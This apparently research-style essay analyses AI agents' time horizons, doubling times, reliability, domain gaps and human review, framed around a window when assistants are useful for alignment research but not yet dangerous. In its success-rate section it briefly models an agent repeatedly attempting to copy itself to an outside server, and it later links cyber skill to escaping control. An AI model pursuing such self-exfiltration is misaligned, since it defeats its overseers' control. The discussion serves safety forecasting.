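At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, lets the agent complete ten times as many steps at the same success rate. Time horizons can therefore keep doubling while progress on short questions seems to stall.

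To test this separately from planning and knowledge, they gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. The models had to look up the words they were given and keep a running total of their numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning first, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

The error rate also rose as the models went on. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns and found that models made more mistakes when the record contained more of them. Larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason before answering weren't affected, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

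GPT-5 could do sums of up to 2,176 steps in one go with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could do up to 432. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5 made an error about once in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about once in 2,000, so both look flawless on any single step.

The formula also implies that, at any fixed accuracy per step, a chain that succeeds 99% of the time is about 69 times shorter than one that succeeds half the time. But real agents can notice and repair mistakes, and keeping a running total is far simpler than doing a research project, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many hours of research an agent can do.

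### What a 50% chance is worth

Gary Marcus thinks 50% is the wrong success rate to look at. In May 2026, METR published a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that generative AI's main problem is reliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't address at all. He also dismissed the worry that the model had "broken" the graph, arguing that METR's tasks were too easy only at 50% and would still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%.

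Marcus is right that a 50% horizon doesn't show how long a task an agent can do dependably. But METR has little choice, because the 50% horizon is the easiest to estimate, with plenty of both successes and failures around it. A 50% success rate can also be very useful. A reader commenting below Marcus's essay pointed out that researchers who check each result can keep the good ones and discard the rest, but that the same rate would be disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers.

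How useful it is depends on the cost of checking. Let D be the cost of doing a task oneself, C the cost of instructing the agent and checking its result, and p the chance that the result is good. Someone who tries the agent first always pays C, and pays D as well if the agent fails, so the average cost is C + (1 − p)D. This is less than D when:

C < p × D

Trying the agent first therefore saves time on average if its success rate p exceeds C/D, the time needed to check the work divided by the time needed to do it yourself. The table applies this rule to three jobs, using invented but plausible times.

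| Job | Doing it oneself | Instructing and checking | Success rate needed | Average gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that existing unit tests cover | 2 hours | 3 minutes | 2.5% | 57 minutes |
| Data analysis | 8 hours | 2 hours | 25% | 2 hours |
| Conceptual argument | 40 hours | 30 hours | 75% | loss of 10 hours |

If good unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right output) already exist, checking an agent's code takes minutes, so an agent that usually fails is still worth trying. A data analysis takes longer to check, because somebody has to read the code, see which data the agent left out and recalculate a few results by hand. Checking a conceptual argument, such as a case that some training method will make an AI system honest, means thinking through most of the problem again, so an agent that is right only half the time wastes the researcher's time.

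These differences are large enough to outweigh many doublings of the horizon. On Opus 4.5's curve, the success rate is 75% for 44-minute tasks and 25% for tasks of about 32 hours. If the ratios in the table held for tasks of every length, the same agent would be worth trying on 32-hour data analyses but not on one-hour conceptual arguments. The real gap is probably wider, because the curve comes from software tasks and agents tend to be worse at work that is hard to check.

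The rule assumes that p is the chance of success on the job at hand. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. A second try after a failure is therefore much less likely to succeed than the first. Zhao cites supporting evidence from Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs is only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the runs were independent, each would need an 84% chance of success, and the task length would typically be more than four times shorter. A researcher who learns which jobs the agent can do will get far more out of it than one who hands over jobs at random.

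It also assumes that checking catches every failure. If nobody checks and a failure wastes L hours, relying on the agent saves time only when (1 − p)L is less than D. Suppose an error in an unchecked eight-hour analysis would misdirect ten people for two weeks, wasting 800 hours. The failure rate must then be below 1%, so the relevant number is the 99% horizon, which nobody can measure.

### A success rate for each edge of the window

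The lower edge of the safe window should be based on a high success rate for any work that people rely on without checking. An assistant that sorts thousands of experiment logs nobody will read has to be right nearly every time. METR's 80% horizon is the strictest measure available for such work, but an 80% success rate is still too low. For code with good tests, the 50% horizon is strict enough, or even too strict. The window can therefore start much earlier for some kinds of alignment research than for others.

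The upper edge needs a low success rate, because an agent has to succeed only once to cause some harms. If an agent that wants to copy itself to an outside server has a 10% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance. Attempts at the same target would tend to fail together, as METR's runs do, but an agent can pick different targets. Supervisors who notice a failed attempt may shut the agent down before it tries again, but even then, a 10% chance of catastrophe is far too high.

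Using different success rates for the two edges can shrink the window drastically. The logistic curve gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 10% horizon of 206 hours, almost nine doublings apart. If assistants become useful when they do one-hour tasks at 80%, and dangerous when they do month-long tasks (about 160 working hours) at 10%, Opus 4.5 would have been too dangerous before it was useful, and there would have been no window. The half-life model puts its 10% horizon at only 16 hours, more than three doublings below the upper edge. METR's older suites have no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so their results can't show which curve is more accurate for month-long tasks.

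## Estimating the doubling time

METR estimates how fast horizons grow by drawing a straight line through the horizons of successive models. It takes the models that set a record, meaning that each had a longer horizon than every model before it, and plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. With logarithms to base 2, each step up the chart is one doubling. Linear regression then finds the line that fits the points best:

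log2 h = a + b × T

- h is the 50% horizon of a record-setting model.
- T is its release date, counted in months from some starting point.
- a is the height of the line at that starting point.
- b is the slope, in doublings per month.

The doubling time D is 1/b. If the line rises by a quarter of a doubling each month, horizons double every four months.

Two models are enough for a rough estimate. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is about 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one about every five months. METR's regression for models since 2023 gives a shorter doubling time of 4.3 months because it also uses the models in between.

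If horizons double every D months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/D) per year. A doubling time of seven months gives a factor of 2^1.71, or 3.3, and one of 3.6 months gives 2^3.33, or 10. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so an error of a month matters much more when horizons double every three months than when they double every seven.

### Published doubling times

METR's original paper, published in March 2025, estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the period 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR introduced the TH1.1 suite and recalculated the trend for both the new and original suites, using three starting dates. The table shows the results and the yearly growth calculated from them.

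| Suite | Models since | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6 times |
| TH1.0 | 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 4.6 times |
| TH1.0 | 2024 | 109 days | none given | 10 times |
| TH1.1, with TH1.0 for the oldest models | 2019 | 197 days | none given | 3.6 times |
| TH1.1 | 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 times |
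| TH1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | none given | 17 times |
| TH2 (provisional) | not stated | 3.6 months (110 days) | 2.1 to 4.9 months | 10 times |

The last row is a second-hand figure for METR's update of November 2026, so it deserves less trust than the others. Its interval is also very wide, from a doubling time of 4.9 months, or about fivefold growth a year, to one of 2.1 months, or about 52-fold. The interval includes both TH1.1 figures for recent models, 131 and 89 days, but excludes the original estimate of seven months.

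If the record horizon is 16 hours today, in a year it would be about 53 hours with a doubling time of seven months, 160 hours (a working month) with 3.6 months, and 280 hours with 89 days.

People often quote one of these doubling times without saying which years it covers. Newsroom America, for instance, reports that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original headline figure was seven months, and four is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

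### Start dates, models and tasks

The start date changes the estimate more than anything else in the table. On TH1.1, moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts the estimated doubling time by more than half. If growth were steadily exponential and the data had no noise, every start date would give the same doubling time, so either the pace has changed or the estimates from later start dates are too noisy to trust.

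Noise is a serious possibility, because a later start leaves fewer models, and TH1.1 has only 11 record-setters. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report already mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but based this on six data points.

Estimates for a single year vary a lot for the same reason. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. One more release can change such an estimate substantially. On TH1.0, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes in November. A line between the two gives a doubling time of about eight months. Claude Opus 4.5, also released in November, had a horizon of 289 minutes, and using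 it as the endpoint instead gives a doubling time of four and a half months.

METR's choice of models also affects the line. METR measures public models and sometimes skips a release, so the trend may lag behind the models developers have internally. Counting only record-setters also favours lucky measurements, since some models set records because their runs happened to go well. The newest horizons are the noisiest, so luck may raise them more than older ones and make recent growth look a little faster than it is.

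Changing the tasks can also change the slope of the trend line. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1, GPT-4's estimated time horizon fell and GPT-5's rose. The gap between these two models, released 29 months apart, grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9. This is the main reason the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

Although the new figure lies within the old interval, METR warns against treating the change as just noise. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so their results should differ by less than the interval implies.

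The horizon estimates for the newest models depend on the fewest tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the evidence for exponential growth also includes the preceding six years and similar trends in other data. That is a good defence of the long-run trend, but it doesn't show whether growth has recently become faster, because that depends on the estimates for the newest models.

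A single recent time horizon is too uncertain to give a precise doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Measured from GPT-5, which came out six months earlier, 12 hours implies a doubling time of three and a half months. The lower end of the interval implies more than ten months, and the upper end six weeks.

### Whether growth sped up in 2024

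Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has sped up on four measures. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It used the following measures, with data mostly from 2023 onwards:

- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons on TH1.1
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
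- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning problems

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which on METR's logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Two others allowed for a break in the trend. One put the break at whatever date fitted best, and the other separated "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from the rest.

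Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted models left out of the fit, because a flexible curve can always be made to fit past data. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to the models up to January 2024 and measured the errors on later models. Then it added the next model and repeated the process. Its main score was the error over the six months after the last model in the fit.

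On three of the four measures, including METR's, curves with some acceleration did better than a single straight line. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models.

Epoch repeated the test with four methods of choosing models, and its broad conclusions held. One method filled in a value for every day between records so that periods with many releases wouldn't count for more than periods with few. Without this, more frequent releases could look like faster progress.

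WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line fitted it best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests that this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Growth on the benchmark is still fast, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months.

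Epoch's test makes a speed-up on METR's tasks likely, but it doesn't establish how fast horizons now grow, because several other accelerating curves also predicted well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point. A fit with two straight lines implies that the doubling time dropped once and then stayed constant, while a hyperbola implies that it keeps shrinking. The two fits can look alike over the few years of available data and still give very different dates for month-long tasks.

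The one-off jump is a reason to distrust the shortest doubling times, because fitting a single line across it makes the jump part of the regular pace. For example, growth at 89 days per doubling from the start of 2024 to late 2025 adds up to nearly eight doublings. If one of those came from a jump that won't happen again, the underlying doubling time would be closer to 100 days.

Lee doubted in April 2026 that anyone could tell whether the acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact. Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which was only two months older, but the interval was too wide to draw much from that. Later models allow a rough check. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon on TH1.1 was 5.3 hours. The three doubling times would have put the record at these lengths by then:

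| Doubling time | Expected record in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 13 hours |
| 131 days | 24 hours |
| 89 days | 48 hours |

Astra's reported horizon, about a working week, is closest to the last of these. The comparison is loose because Astra's figure comes from a new suite and Opus 4.5's true horizon could have been as long as 12 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the 131-day pace would have reached well over a working week, while the seven-month pace would have reached only about 31 hours. The comparison is therefore evidence against seven months, but it doesn't distinguish between 131 days and 89.

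Defining the horizon differently can give a much shorter doubling time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human baseliners, rather than the length at which the model reaches a fixed success rate. This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. On the human-relative measure, models would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

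Much of this difference may arise because the measure marks the point where the model's success curve crosses the human one. When the two curves have similar slopes, a small upward shift in one moves the crossing a long way. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the model's, the crossing moves about 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon, which matches the ratio between the two doubling times. The result also depends heavily on failed human attempts, and a baseliner who gave up early may have been able to finish. Together, these problems make the result weak evidence that the models were improving faster than METR's line shows.

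For tasks like METR's, about four months is a reasonable central estimate of the current doubling time. It is close to the TH1.1 figure for models since 2023 and well inside the TH2 interval. Calculations that use it should also be run with three months and with seven. The seven-month case is worth including because part of the recent speed-up may come from a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of the computing budget and can't expand as quickly.

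### Errors in the human times

METR knows the human time for most tasks only roughly, but this damages the doubling time much less than it damages the horizons. Suppose every recorded time is too long by the same factor c. Each model's measured horizon is then too long by that factor as well, and on the logarithmic chart:

log2(c × h) = log2 c + log2 h

Every point moves up by log2 c, and so does the line. Its slope stays the same, so the doubling time does too.

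An error in recorded task times that grows with task length changes the estimated doubling time. Suppose the recorded times are correct for four-minute tasks, but tasks recorded as 16 hours actually take eight, with the error growing steadily in between. A model with a measured horizon of 16 hours would then have a true horizon of eight hours. Growth from four minutes would be 6.9 doublings instead of the measured 7.9, so a measured doubling time of four months would really be about 4.6 months. If tasks recorded as 16 hours actually took 32, the true doubling time would be about 3.6 months.

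METR has already corrected one error that changed the slope of the trend line, although it came from the curve fitting and not from the human times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the March 2026 correction to the regularization penalty lowered the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. If GPT-4's estimate stayed the same, the drop in Opus 4.6's estimate lengthens the doubling time calculated from the two models by about 4%.

 

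ErnestScribbler tested the human times directly in November 2026, in a reanalysis that carries their uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is less than two weeks for a doubling time of four months. The horizons were much less stable. Their intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the estimated date on which a model reaches a given horizon could be off by almost five months even if the doubling time is right.

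METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. This possible bias is untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. Stronger people finish sooner, so the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones. Hard tasks are mostly long, so the error would grow with task length, and horizons would be growing faster than the line shows. A bias in the estimated lengths of TH2's longest tasks would distort the doubling time in the same way, however many models METR tests.

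### What a scale in hours can answer

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any growth rate for AI capability. Lewis argues that saying whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling requires a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature. No such scale exists for capability. A small gain in a benchmark score can be a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. For a task like making scientific breakthroughs, any success at all would be transformative, and a better success rate after that would matter much less.

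Benchmarks can therefore usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Lewis argues that a ranking alone can't show how fast AI is progressing or whether it is accelerating.

Time horizons avoid part of this problem because they are measured in hours, so a doubling always means tasks that take a person twice as long. Measurements could therefore disprove the claim that the record horizon doubled in four months. But because that claim is about task length, it doesn't imply that the newer model is twice as capable, or that going from one hour to two was as large an improvement as going from 16 to 32.

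Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the measure. Epoch's finding means that the logarithm of the horizon has been rising faster, but a different measure of the same models could show steady or even slowing progress. On long chains of steps, for instance, the horizon can keep doubling while accuracy per step barely rises.

If the safe window begins and ends at particular task lengths, we can estimate it from the dates on which the time horizon passes those lengths, without a scale of capability. Relabelling the axis doesn't change dates that have already passed. Predicting future dates by extending the line, however, assumes that doublings among week-long and month-long tasks will take as long as doublings among shorter ones did. Measuring tasks in hours doesn't guarantee this, and only measurements on longer tasks can show whether it is true.

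*The “Length” of “Horizons”* doubts that task length captures what makes an agent capable. People are the only good example of capable agents, and the essay's author can't see how the "time horizon" of Isaac Newton's or James Watt's mind would explain their achievements. Many of their contemporaries could presumably also work on one project for years. Similarly, a one-month horizon would show that an agent can complete a month of well-specified work, but not that it can choose a problem worth spending a month on.

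## Correcting for the type of task

METR's horizons come almost entirely from software, machine-learning and security tasks that a program can score. To apply them to another kind of work, we need to know how the horizon for that work compares with METR's, and whether it doubles as fast. People often confuse these two questions. Evidence that agents are bad at a certain kind of work shows that the horizon is short, but it could still be growing as fast as METR's.

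A shorter horizon delays everything by the same amount. If agents' horizon on some kind of work is k times shorter than METR's, and both double every D months, it reaches any given length later by:

delay = D × log2 k

If time horizons double every four months, a kind of work with a horizon eight times shorter is 12 months behind. A longer doubling time delays long tasks more than short ones. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of one working month (160 hours) on four hypothetical kinds of work.

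| Horizon today | Doubling time | Time until it reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 4 months | 13 months |
| 2 hours | 4 months | 25 months |
| 16 hours | 7 months | 23 months |
| 2 hours | 7 months | 44 months |

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks without running any new experiments. Most benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to fit both the 50% horizon h and the steepness β. For those, METR assumed that β was 0.6, the average on its own suite. It then looked for the value of h at which the curve, averaged over all the tasks, gave the published score. For multiple-choice questions it also allowed for guessing:

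P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

This is METR's usual curve except for c, the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, c is 0.25, so a model gets 62.5% of questions right when they are as long as its horizon. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

These were the results for the best models of spring 2025, whose horizons newer models have long since passed:

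| Kind of work | Benchmarks | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics contests, science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or web browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving | user reports on Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |
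| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | not meaningful | not meaningful |

The first two rows show a 50-fold gap. A model that could do an hour or two of programming could do only a minute or two of clicking through menus and filling in forms. METR put computer use about two years behind, which agrees with the formula above, since 50-fold is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months each. Part of the gap may have come from one weak skill, clicking in the right place. OSWorld reported misplaced mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it examined, often after the agent had planned the right steps. That part of the gap could close quickly once somebody improves the tools.

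Horizons can also be far longer than those METR measured. METR cites a remark by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

The human times behind these comparisons are much rougher than those for METR's own suite. For the MATH benchmark, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used the times that similar problems had taken him when he prepared for job interviews. Human times also depend on whether people have AI help, which lets them finish sooner and so makes the same AI model's horizon look shorter. *WeirdML Time Horizons* assumes an AI researcher working without AI help, while METR let people use language models on its RE-Bench tasks.

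Errors of this kind could easily explain a difference between 50 and 100 minutes, but are unlikely to explain a 50-fold gap. Even the large systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered for METR's own human times would change horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

The growth rates are less certain than the gap, largely because METR had to assume the steepness, β. To get from 50% to 80% success on tasks of one length, a model's horizon must double ln 4 / β times, which is 2.3 doublings if β is 0.6 and 1.2 doublings if β is 1.2. If METR assumes 0.6 and the true value is 1.2, its estimated growth rate is twice the true rate. METR found an error in this direction on LiveCodeBench, where it had enough data to calculate the trend both ways.

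METR couldn't make that check for OSWorld, so the evidence that computer use was improving as fast as programming is weak. It also says it had too few fields with short horizons to know whether such fields catch up or stagnate. This uncertainty matters for research because when AI systems can do a whole project will depend largely on when they learn the last skills it requires.

Driving was the only field with a clearly slower pace. METR counted an hour of driving without a human takeover as a success on an hour-long task, and calculated the horizon from average distances between takeovers. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for the calculation. The twenty-month doubling time may therefore describe Tesla's product better than the best driving systems.

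METR found that a video's length hardly affected the difficulty of questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slope gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would be misleading because a question about a long film may need no more steps than a question about a short clip. METR left out benchmarks on which most models had a β below 0.25, meaning that doubling the task's length reduced the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28.

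Pay was no better than video length as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. It is worth checking that longer tasks are harder for agents in a given field before dividing METR's horizon by a correction factor. If they aren't, a plain success rate is more informative than a horizon.

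METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the faster pace since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to check. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI developers have deliberately targeted and where a program can check the answers. The recent four-month doubling time is a reasonable assumption for work that can be checked automatically. For other research, the older seven-month figure should get at least as much weight.

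### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that these horizons doubled every eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and newer models have since exceeded that trend.

AISI's first estimate, compared with METR's, implied that cyber skills were improving only about half as fast as software skills. A few months later, that difference had almost disappeared. Estimates of the doubling time within one field can evidently change by nearly a factor of two in a few months, so a difference of that size between two fields is weak evidence that one is improving more slowly.

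METR's suite also includes cyber tasks, which aren't spread evenly across task lengths. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite were mostly about cybersecurity and machine learning. A model that improved at those two subjects could therefore appear to have become better at longer tasks in general. Including every kind of work at every length would separate these two kinds of improvement, but it would require many more tasks.

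Fast growth in cyber skills is a particular concern for the safe window because breaking into computers could help an agent escape control. The window's upper edge may therefore depend more on the cyber time horizon than on the average over METR's suite. If agents' cyber skills are ahead of their research skills, the window is shorter than an estimate based on METR's single line.

### Messy tasks

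In its original paper, METR tried to measure how much the untidiness of real work matters. It listed 16 features that make real tasks harder, which it called messiness factors, and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every factor present. For example, a task gets a point if:

- it comes from real life
- it requires careful use of a limited resource
- a mistake can be irreversible
- the environment changes while the agent is working
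- the agent has to coordinate with others in real time
- the instructions don't spell out how the result will be scored

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored more than 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each additional point on the messiness scale lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. Success rates were lower on the messier tasks but improved over time at a similar pace to those on the tidier ones, and METR saw no sign of a plateau. This is some of the best evidence that agents can be worse at one type of task than another and still improve at a similar rate on both.

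By a rough calculation, one extra point, which goes with a fall from 50% to 42% success, has the same effect on the models of early 2025 as making the task about 1.4 times as long, or a little under half a doubling. A research paper has 6 to 12 more points than the average METR task. If every point has the same effect, the horizon for such work is three to five and a half doublings shorter, or 7 to 45 times shorter. With a doubling time of four months, agents would reach a given horizon on such work 11 to 22 months later than on METR's tasks.

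That range is only a guide to the size of the correction, because it assumes that the effects of the factors add up and extends them to tasks messier than any METR tested. The finding about growth doesn't cover such tasks either, since even the "messier" tasks scored 8 at most. Those tasks also had automatic scoring, which tends to reduce open-endedness and the need for value judgments, according to a passage in METR's paper that Witkin quotes. The comparison therefore shows that agents kept improving on moderately messy engineering tasks, but not that they did so on work that consists mostly of judgment.

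### Passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer

An agent can pass every test and still produce work that people don't want to use. In August 2025 METR compared test results with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task. METR ran the tests that the projects' developers had written for that task and had people review the work as they would a colleague's.

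The agent passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its work was ready to go into the project without changes. Even the working code had problems such as missing tests, poor documentation or bad formatting. METR estimated that the passing work needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a person's time on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. METR cites the drop from 38% to zero as one reason for its warning that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

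An agent with a result of 0% could still be worth using. If a task takes a person 75 minutes and repairing the agent's work takes 25, the agent saves 50 minutes whenever it passes, minus the time spent instructing it and reading its code. An alignment researcher who needs a script for a single experiment may not care about its formatting. The study is much worse news for anyone hoping to let agents build large systems unsupervised, because small defects in one part make every later part harder to write.

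METR followed this up in March 2026 with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for three projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, some for code quality and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

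Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also showed them human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR adjusted for this when it estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' passing changes. The agents were still at a disadvantage, because human contributors normally get comments and a chance to revise their work, and the agents did not.

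To make this correction, multiplying the success rate at the relevant task length by the share of passing work that reviewers accept at that length is safer than dividing the horizon by a fixed number, which assumes that acceptance only shifts METR's curve. If maintainers rejected half of an agent's passing work at every task length, its rate of accepted work could never rise above 50%, so it would hardly have a 50% horizon at all. That case is probably too extreme, because maintainers are likely to reject less of the short and simple work.

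The study also found that the share of work that maintainers would accept rose more slowly than the share that passed the tests, by nearly ten percentage points a year. METR regarded this as only suggestive. The messiness comparison found a lower level of performance but the same pace of improvement. If the slower growth here holds up, it counts against assuming that a lower level always comes with the same pace.

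### Expensive experiments

METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train models on similar ones. In much of AI research, though, an experiment may occupy many chips for days, so the researcher has to choose carefully which ideas to try.

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for this kind of work, the "expenditure horizon". It is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher need the same amount of money to achieve the same improvement, counting human labour, computing power for experiments and the cost of running the AI. On smaller budgets the agent is usually cheaper, and on larger ones the human is the better choice.

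The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had made 82 improvements since May 2024, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort separately. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went into ideas that didn't work.

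METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. On closer checking, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

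At METR's hourly rate, $3,300 buys about 22 hours of human work. The best of these agents could therefore compete with a researcher on a budget equal to roughly three days of labour, but not on a larger one. The 22 hours is not a 50% horizon, because it depends on prices, not on a success rate. The estimate of human effort is also very uncertain, and contestants had already found the easy improvements. Unlike an ordinary coding task, the test includes the cost of pursuing bad ideas.

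The older models made no progress and the newer ones made some, so this ability is growing too. One contest and six models are far too little data to estimate a doubling time.

### Judgment tasks

Kinniment and colleagues included two tests of judgment in METR's update of November 2026.

One asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers, who design evaluations for a living, scored the designs and found none useful. Newsroom America, which reported this result, also says that METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

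These two results are compatible, because METR wouldn't necessarily use a design graded just above the bar. An evaluation can be sensible and workable and still measure nothing that METR needs to know. For a laboratory deciding what to delegate today, the lack of any useful design matters more than the grade. The rise in the grade is better evidence about next year, because it shows that models have improved at a task where no program can give them feedback.

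It doesn't show how fast they are improving. A change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" could be a small step or a very large one, so two grades on such a scale can't give a doubling time. The scores also come from the staff of one organisation, and other researchers may not share their taste in evaluations.

In the other test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The data probably came from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a set of conceptual arguments with ratings. METR (2026) used LMCA as one of five tasks to test, before release, whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

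A set of rated arguments makes judgment easier to test, because a program can compare a model's scores with the existing ratings. But the ratings are themselves judgments, and a model that noticed a flaw the raters had missed would lose marks for it. Poor agreement with careful human raters is still a bad sign in an assistant, particularly for alignment research, where much of the work is deciding whether arguments for a method's safety are sound.

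Newsroom America gives the usual explanation for this weakness. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, where a program can check each attempt within moments. It is much harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A researcher may not find out for a year whether a chosen direction was good, and by then many other things will have affected the result.

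How fast AI improves at hard-to-check work depends on how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to it. If they carry over well, judgment will lag behind coding but improve at about the same pace. If judgment improves only when developers find a way to train it directly, the gap will widen with every doubling of METR's horizon. The better grades for evaluation design suggest some carry-over, though developers may also have trained the newer models on similar work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed the new tests, wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks and thinks much more work is needed.

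Human time may also be the wrong scale for this kind of work, because it leaves out expertise. A scientist can choose her next project in an afternoon only because she has years of experience, so an agent with a four-hour horizon may not be able to do the same.

### What this means for research activities

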